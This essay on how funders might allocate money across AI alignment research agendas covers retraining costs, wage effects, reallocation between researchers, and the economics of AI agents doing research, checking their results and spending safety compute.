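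Across about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a request for applications, the scientist applied in roughly one in 1,800. Similarity to the scientist's past work mattered much more than the money on offer. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times as large an effect as being at the 80th percentile.

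Myers estimates that moving a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. The estimate in an earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), was an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small change. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, a close next project would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. In Myers's illustration, work on a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV is one standard deviation further away.

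Part of the cost is equipment, since a single laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000. Most alignment researchers don't own such instruments, so they may be cheaper to move. But Myers also attributes the cost to specialised knowledge and scientists' preferences about what they work on, and both apply to alignment research. The fourfold figure may be too high even for medicine, because NIH staff often use these requests to fill gaps in neglected areas. Scientists may have avoided some of those topics because they seemed unpromising, even if they were close to their own work.

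Targeted grants may be worth their high price. The 2018 draft found that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about the same. The published paper is more favourable, reporting that targeted grants may more than make up for their extra cost because they attract applications from more productive scientists.

Researchers who move may also do less influential work. A study of papers and patents found that the impact of research declines as scientists move further from their earlier focus, a pattern called the "pivot penalty". In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praised the study's data but thought it had neglected other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer.

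The penalty can reverse when a whole field changes direction. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 machine-learning scientists through the rise of deep learning, which took off after the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012. Those who stuck to their earlier topics published more papers, but after 2012 their work had less impact, measured by citations. Scientists who had been successful or belonged to established teams were slower to adapt, so a funder may find it hardest to move the people it most wants on the new agenda. Bao and colleagues limit their conclusions to fast changes of this kind, and their results are little evidence of what happens when a funder moves people to an agenda nobody else is joining.

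Even after a short period of retraining, a group takes a while to make up the lost output. Suppose the group of 20 that moves in the invented example produces nothing for its first six months. It loses the 7.3 results it would otherwise have produced on the new agenda. Afterwards it produces 2.9 more results a year than if it had stayed, so it breaks even two and a half years after the move, or later if the new agenda depletes in the meantime.

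### Paying more for the same researchers

If an agenda has few qualified researchers, extra money may simply raise their pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used American wage data and found that government research spending raised wages significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. This happened because most research spending goes on salaries, and the supply of scientists responds little to pay, at least in the short run. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research funding works may be 30–50% too high.

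Each new hire can cost much more than their own salary. Suppose an agenda employs 40 people at $200,000 each and wants five more. If it has to offer $240,000 to attract them and raise everyone else's pay to match, the five hires cost $1.2 million in salaries plus $1.6 million in raises, or $560,000 each.

Moving money needn't have this effect if the people who lose funding on the old agenda can do the work on the new one. If they can't, the funder cuts jobs on one agenda while paying more for scarce specialists on the other. McAleese counted only about 8 people at organisations devoted to agent foundations, so a large grant to that agenda would mostly have to go to recruiting people from elsewhere or raising the pay of those already there.

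Higher pay on one agenda can also take people away from others. Goolsbee found that government spending crowded out research at companies that received none of it, because they had to pay higher wages too. An alignment funder that raises salaries on a favoured agenda might weaken another agenda it supports.

### Starting an agenda and leaving one

A new agenda needs someone to lead it. Muehlhauser writes that Coefficient Giving's AI teams haven't received good applications to fill many critical gaps, so staff look for suitable people themselves. This takes far more of their time per dollar than reviewing applications, and they closed a request for proposals to make room for it. Since grantmakers are already scarce, a funder that starts an agenda may have to forgo several ordinary grants because nobody has time to investigate them.

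In the invented example, the move sends five experienced researchers and 15 newcomers to the new agenda. The five come from the old agenda, so they have to supervise the newcomers while learning the subject themselves. If the funder sent only newcomers, the calculated output would barely change (26.0 results instead of 26.3), but nobody would supervise them. A funder could move a few senior people first and add newcomers once there is enough for them to do.

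Early money can be very valuable if a new group succeeds. *When you donate can matter more than where* argues that the first donation to the MATS fellowship programme was worth orders of magnitude more than an extra donation is now. Its other example is Timaeus, an alignment research group whose founder said that early support let it begin months sooner. Both groups survived, but the average value of early grants also depends on those that fail. If one in 20 such grants succeeds, each success is worth 100 ordinary grants, and the failures are worth nothing, the average early grant is worth five ordinary ones.

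Moving money can harm the agenda that loses it more than the funder intended. Tham (2020) studied laboratories whose NIH grants were delayed at renewal. Over the two years around the delay, they cut spending by more than 20% in an average month and by more than 90% at the lowest point. Most of the cut came from payments to staff, though less so in laboratories with other grants. If a funder moves money abruptly and later wants to move it back, the old team may be gone.

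Gradual changes are usually cheaper. If the cost of a change rises with the square of the number of people moved in a year, moving 20 people at once costs four times as much as moving five a year for four years. Issues in Science and Technology's *Be Careful What You Wish For* applies this reasoning to the doubling of the NIH budget. The number of postdocs rose rapidly, and when growth slowed, they had fewer chances to run their own laboratories than when they entered the field. However, gradual change also means the funder waits longer for the results of the new agenda.

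### Remedies that work on the old agenda

If dilution is the problem, better selection raises output without adding anyone. Suppose a programme hires the top 1% of candidates, ranked by a score that has a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of ability. In the earlier model, raising that correlation to 0.7 makes the average recruit about 27% more able, a larger gain than the 10–16% from finding a second pool. MATS's application data explained less than half of the variation in mentors' ratings, so selection may have room to improve, though nobody knows how much of a researcher's later success any test could predict.

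Higher pay helps if able people are choosing other work for the money. A raise for everyone is expensive for the reason Goolsbee gives, and it attracts weaker applicants too, so its success depends on good selection. Fellowships for particular candidates avoid some of the cost, unless existing staff demand the same pay.

Training can raise the ability of people already hired. If it raised the newcomers' output on the invented agenda from 0.75 to 0.90 of a veteran's, the agenda would produce 20.5 results a year instead of 18. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, point out that doing research also trains researchers. They see this as a reason to favour younger researchers over equally competent older ones, who have less time left to use what they learn.

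Training more people can also relieve the pressure on wages. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, the economist Paul Romer argues that American policymakers subsidised companies' demand for scientists without asking whether universities could supply more. An alignment funder makes the same mistake if it offers more research grants when too few people are able to use them. But the American college expansion showed that more graduates need not mean more people of high ability.

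Shared tools can reduce coordination overhead, giving some of the benefit of splitting a team. If better software and clearer documentation halved the loss from each extra colleague, the 40 people would produce 22.0 results as a single team, close to the 23.3 from two separate groups. Tools make sense when a project is hard to divide, such as one large experiment. When a project is easy to divide, smaller teams cost less, as long as somebody checks that they aren't all working on the same problems.

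Moving money usually makes most sense when depletion is the cause of falling returns, but a new instrument may do better. If the instrument restored the old agenda to its original yield, the two groups of 20 would produce 29.2 results if both stayed, against 26.3 if one moved. The NIH has used targeted grants in this way, and in one request it asked for new technologies to study the human microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body. But a funder can't count on an instrument working, and one that only speeds up the search will use up the remaining problems sooner.

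### Moving money between researchers

A funder can also leave the topics alone and change who gets the money. Using their survey of American professors, Bertolotti and colleagues compared the present allocation with one that would maximise output within each of five broad fields, such as the natural sciences. The total budget of each field stayed the same, but researchers could change how they spent their time. Output rose by 130–160%. To get that much more from the present allocation, research budgets would have to rise by about 40%, or roughly $14 billion a year. (The percentage for money is lower partly because guaranteed funding lets researchers spend less time applying for grants.)

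Almost all of the gain comes from moving money, since moving administrative duties alone raised output by about 1%. Budgets vary about 20% less in the best allocation than they do now, so the gain doesn't come from concentrating money on fewer people. The smaller variation suggests that the present differences in budget often favour the wrong researchers.

The estimated gains from moving money are large because Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that researchers' productivity varies widely. Even within narrower fields, researchers at the 90th percentile believe they are about 30 times as productive as those at the 10th. Suppose output depends equally on a researcher's time and money, everyone starts with the same budget, and productivity follows a lognormal distribution. With this spread, moving money to the more productive researchers raises total output by about 140%. On the invented agenda,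 where newcomers are 0.75 times as able as veterans, the same reallocation raises output by less than 1%. Moving money between researchers therefore remedies dilution only if the gap between strong and weak researchers is very large.

Bertolotti and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds because the survey answers may be biased. Funders would also have trouble identifying who should get more money, since rank, demographic characteristics and publication record explain little of who has too much or too little. Researchers with more grants and publications tend to have somewhat more than the model's recommended amount, so a funder who backs the best-known names could make the allocation worse. Women have about $10,000 a year less than the recommended amount.

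### Grants that one funder leaves to others

Some of the largest differences in returns may be between grants that different funders are willing to make. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving says it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that it believes are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of Good Ventures, its main funder. If each result from the fresh agenda in the invented example were worth twice as much as one from the old agenda, moving half the staff there would more than double the value of their output. A gap of this size would outweigh most of the effects considered so far.

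But much of the gap comes from who gives the money. Coefficient Giving says Good Ventures declines to fund some outstanding opportunities, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy. Policy organisations also have more influence when their donors are diverse. Many grantees want less than half of their budget to come from any one source, so each outside dollar may let Good Ventures give about one more.

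That matching can account for much of the multiple. Suppose a dollar given to an organisation does 1.5 times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar, which we count as 1 unit. An outside donor's dollar brings in a second dollar, and together they do 3 units of good. The second dollar would have done 1 unit elsewhere, so the outside dollar has added 2. If each dollar to the organisation did 3 units of good instead of 1.5, the outside dollar would add 5.

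Coefficient Giving's other reasons are that independent donors can correct its blind spots and that AI safety as a whole is underfunded. It estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to reduce climate risk in 2023 as to AI safety and security in 2024. But general underfunding would also raise the value of Good Ventures' own marginal grant, so it can't explain why other grants are 2 to 5 times better.

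The estimate is the funder's own judgement, published to attract donors before the large increase in its grants in 2026. It covers policy and security as well as alignment research. Benjamin Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2025) gives an example more relevant to alignment agendas. Todd, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists most work on agent foundations among the things that Coefficient Giving considered below its funding bar, and adds that Coefficient Giving could be wrong about some of them. A donor who thinks it is wrong about agent foundations could get a high return there, but would be relying on a different view of how much the agenda's results are worth, which was the assumption that mattered most in the invented example.

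## What changes when AI systems do the research?

A funder can also pay for research by AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a code editor to work through a task on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the gain may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

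### Copies don't get weaker

Each copy of an AI model is as able as the first. In the earlier example, hiring ten times as many people for a research agenda produced only about seven times the output, because the newcomers were less able. Ten times as many copies of a model supply ten times the labour, before any losses to duplication or coordination.

Output per agent can still fall as agents take on harder tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A team with few agents will give them the tasks they do best. With more agents, it also has to give them tasks they often fail at, so returns fall much as they do with weaker recruits.

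Agents may also cost more than the researchers they replace. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would, hypothetically, have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents therefore do as much as ten without, the agents raise output per person by two thirds. At the $200,000 salary used earlier and 250 working days a year, the four people replaced would cost $3,200 a day. Agents for the other six would cost $14,400 a day at list prices, or 4.5 times as much.

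Agents look cheaper to an AI company than to an outside funder, because the company doesn't pay list prices for its own models and its researchers may earn far more than $200,000. The survey answers are also guesses, and a thrifty team could use agents only for the tasks they do well. But if each of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers used $2,400 worth of agents a day, they would spend $360 million a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving granted for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025.

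### Copies think alike

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared software project the same name. If 30 agents chose research problems this way, they would cover at most 13 different ones. Thirty people choosing at random from a list of 100 would cover about 26.

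The agents had no reason to choose different branch names, because the names didn't matter. But they also made similar choices when they had more reason to differ. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built either ray tracers (programs that draw images by simulating light) or compilers that can compile themselves, even though they could talk to each other throughout. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

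Second attempts are also less useful when agents think alike. Suppose an agent finishes 46% of its tasks. If a second copy's chances are independent of the first's, the two together finish 71% (1 − 0.54²). If both copies succeed and fail on the same tasks, they still finish only 46%. The true figure is probably in between, and a funder can measure it by giving two copies the same sample of tasks.

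The obvious way to keep agents from doing the same work is to assign each one a task, but someone then has to choose the tasks. Agents can also start from different material or run on different models. Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds to behave less alike than those in its experiments, but still more alike than people would.

### When several agents beat one

Groups of agents do best when they can divide the work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Independent agents that Anthropic assigned to separate sections of the code found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The coordinating group found about three times as many flaws per token.

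But the independent agents had been told to look in the core code, and about half of the 266 flaws were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found flaws at a similar cost. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from being free to search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. A funder could give independent agents the same freedom.

Groups of AI agents do worse when the parts of a task depend on each other. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game together in 12 hours. With two older models, the share of proposed code changes that made it into the game fell steeply as the groups grew. Eighty agents running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes and completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Some newer models avoided conflicts by having each agent keep to its own files, so they hardly collaborated. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent model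 in the test, both shared code and got most of its changes accepted. Giving the agents set roles or a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

A single agent can beat a group if it can hold all the relevant information. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time.

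AI agents also use more tokens when they work in groups. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that a group uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, because agents read the same background material, send each other messages and summarise their work for the next agent. A group is worth the extra tokens only if it finishes a task that one agent can't, or finishes it sooner.

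*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the largest test so far, in which 1,000 agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. If every agent had to coordinate with every other, there would be 499,500 pairs. Instead, one lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, and all of them used a shared database to claim tasks and record what they had finished. This structure mattered because Anthropic's early attempts at such a proof had failed when agents lost track of the project.

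The team took 28.7 hours. In an earlier run, dozens of agents and a researcher took 11 days, about nine times as long. The later team was faster because it needed only a third as many output tokens and produced them three times as fast. If "dozens" means 50, it had 20 times as many agents, so each wrote only about 15% as many tokens an hour as the earlier agents did.

We can't tell how much of that drop was coordination overhead, because agents may also have been waiting for Lean to check their proofs. The comparison also favors the larger team, which ran a newer model and started with 47 intermediate results from the first proof. Still, the larger team finished without a researcher directing it, which suggests that coordination is a smaller obstacle for agents than for people when they can split the work and a computer can check each piece.

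### Who checks the results?

Outside formal mathematics, people usually have to check what agents produce. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and an agent succeeds 46% of the time. If checking each attempt takes an hour, a researcher gets about 18 correct results in a 40-hour week of checking, compared with 13 from doing the tasks alone. If checking takes two hours, the researcher gets only about 9 and would do better without agents. Agents save time only if checking an attempt takes less than the time a person needs for the task multiplied by the agent's success rate. That limit is about 1.4 hours here, and it would be 45 minutes at a success rate of 25%.

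Once a researcher spends all their working time checking AI agents' results, adding more agents doesn't increase output. Output can still rise if the agents succeed more often or if their results become quicker to check.

People often also have to help during the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, covers tasks of four to eight hours in the first half of the year. More than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

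Studies of software suggest that checking and finishing code now limits output more than writing it does. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). With a 180% rise, releases per unit of coding activity fell by more than half. Downloads did not rise in proportion either, so some of the extra software may have been of little use.

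*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) reports a more hopeful result from 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But a firm reverses only the mistakes it notices, and errors in research can go unnoticed for years.

Academic reviewers are facing a similar increase. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had 1,665 submissions for its 2027 edition by November 2026, about twice as many as before. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference now limits authors to five submissions and requires a video in which an author explains the work. This moves some of the work of checking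 from reviewers to authors, who may otherwise have little reason to check their papers carefully.

Errors can also spread quickly when results build on each other. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that relied on it. It also revised 14 others that day.

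Other agents can do some of the checking. In the search for security flaws, the 45 agents reviewed one another's findings and a separate agent made the final decision. But a copy that shares the author's blind spots is likely to miss the same mistakes. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors, two independent reviewers together miss 4%, while two that miss the same errors still miss 20%.

### Using up problems faster

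In the earlier pool model, ten researchers take six years to find about 70 of the 100 results. In October 2026, each OpenAI researcher had agents running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, the ten would reach the same point in less than 11 months. Going by the survey answers above, a researcher's agents together add only about two thirds of a person's output, so an agent's workday is worth about 0.12 of a person's and the ten would take 3.6 years.

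The second estimate is closer to what METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found at Anthropic. It measured progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

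OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median agent use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, a doubling about every five weeks. At that pace, half of all the agent work ever done in the department would have happened in the previous five weeks. Agents could therefore use up the problems in a new research agenda between two annual grant reviews.

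Agents will probably first use up the problems they can solve, leaving those that need human judgement. Their output will then fall, even if people still find plenty to do. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and to become the main bottleneck. If agents do 60 of the 100 hours of work in a project, the project can go at most 2.5 times as fast, however many agents there are.

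The experiment on security flaws can be used to estimate how many flaws remain, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by marking some and seeing what share of the next catch has marks. The coordinating agents found 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws, or 57%. They found about 133 flaws in the core code, so if that was also 57% of the total, there were about 233, of which about 90 were found by neither group. Copies that notice the same flaws make the overlap too large, so the true number left is probably higher. A funder could estimate how much is left to find in an alignment agenda by having two separate groups search for results in the same area, preferably with different models.

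### A model of compute for safety research

Money for agents is largely money for compute, and economists have begun to model what compute buys in safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers an AI lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies the risk of a catastrophe in any month by e^(−S). The stock grows by

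0.086 × (½ + ½ √(s / 5%))

a month, where s is the share of the lab's compute that goes to safety. At a share of 5%, six months of research cuts the risk by about 40%.

Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute because it comes from studying models the lab has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% raises the rate of learning by about a fifth, and quadrupling it raises the rate by half. At 5%, one more unit of safety compute adds a quarter as much learning as the average unit.

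In Gan's model, learning depends on the share of the lab's compute used, not the amount. Gan assumes that the lab's total compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share uses eight times as much compute after 18 months but adds the same amount of knowledge each month. The relationship between knowledge and the absolute amount of compute is therefore close to the logarithmic rule.

The baseline model has no other form of depletion, and its knowledge never goes out of date. That assumption would be wrong if new AI models broke old safety methods. If a tenth of the knowledge lost its value each month, 18 months of research at a 5% share would cut the risk by about half instead of nearly four fifths. Gan relaxes this assumption in a separate exercise.

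Gan finds that a lab should use more of its safety compute early, because early knowledge lowers the risk for longer. Under Gan's assumptions, taking extra compute from customers and using it early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower, but these figures are not forecasts. The advice to use compute early no longer holds if safety research becomes more productive fast enough, and agents that doubled their success rate between March and October could make that happen. A funder who waits a year may get better agents for the same money, but has less time to use the agents' findings.

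### What carries over to alignment

The evidence from mathematics and software is most useful for alignment tasks whose results are easy to check. A computer can check a Lean proof, and a programmer can test whether a reported security flaw is real. Some alignment work is similar, such as building software for experiments or proving a theorem in agent foundations. But Lean can't check whether the theorem's definitions capture what researchers mean by a goal. There is also no quick test of whether a model that behaves well in every experiment would still do so in a situation nobody has tried. Checking such a claim may take longer than producing it, in which case agents save no time even if they are usually right.

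For a funder, agents mainly relieve the shortage of people who can do well-defined tasks. They help less with choosing those tasks, at least for now. OpenAI's researchers complained about agents' research judgement, and when they sampled ideas from the development of GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for Astra's successor, and one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

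Compute is likely to become scarcer, because agents can propose experiments faster than a group can run them. This could matter more in alignment than in most sciences, because alignment experiments, like those in computer vision, involve training and running models. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from computer-vision research that a firm using deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as ordinary American research in science and engineering, though their data end in 2021, before agents could do research. A funder who pays for agents but not for experiments may end up with more untested ideas.

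It is harder to hire experienced reviewers than to buy compute, and alignment research already had too few senior people before agents arrived. A funder can pay for tests that make results quicker to check, or pay other groups to repeat important experiments. It also has to decide how senior researchers divide their time between checking agents' work and supervising newcomers. An hour spent on an agent's report produces at most one more checked result, while a newcomer who gets four hours of supervision a week may be able to review agents' work in a few years.
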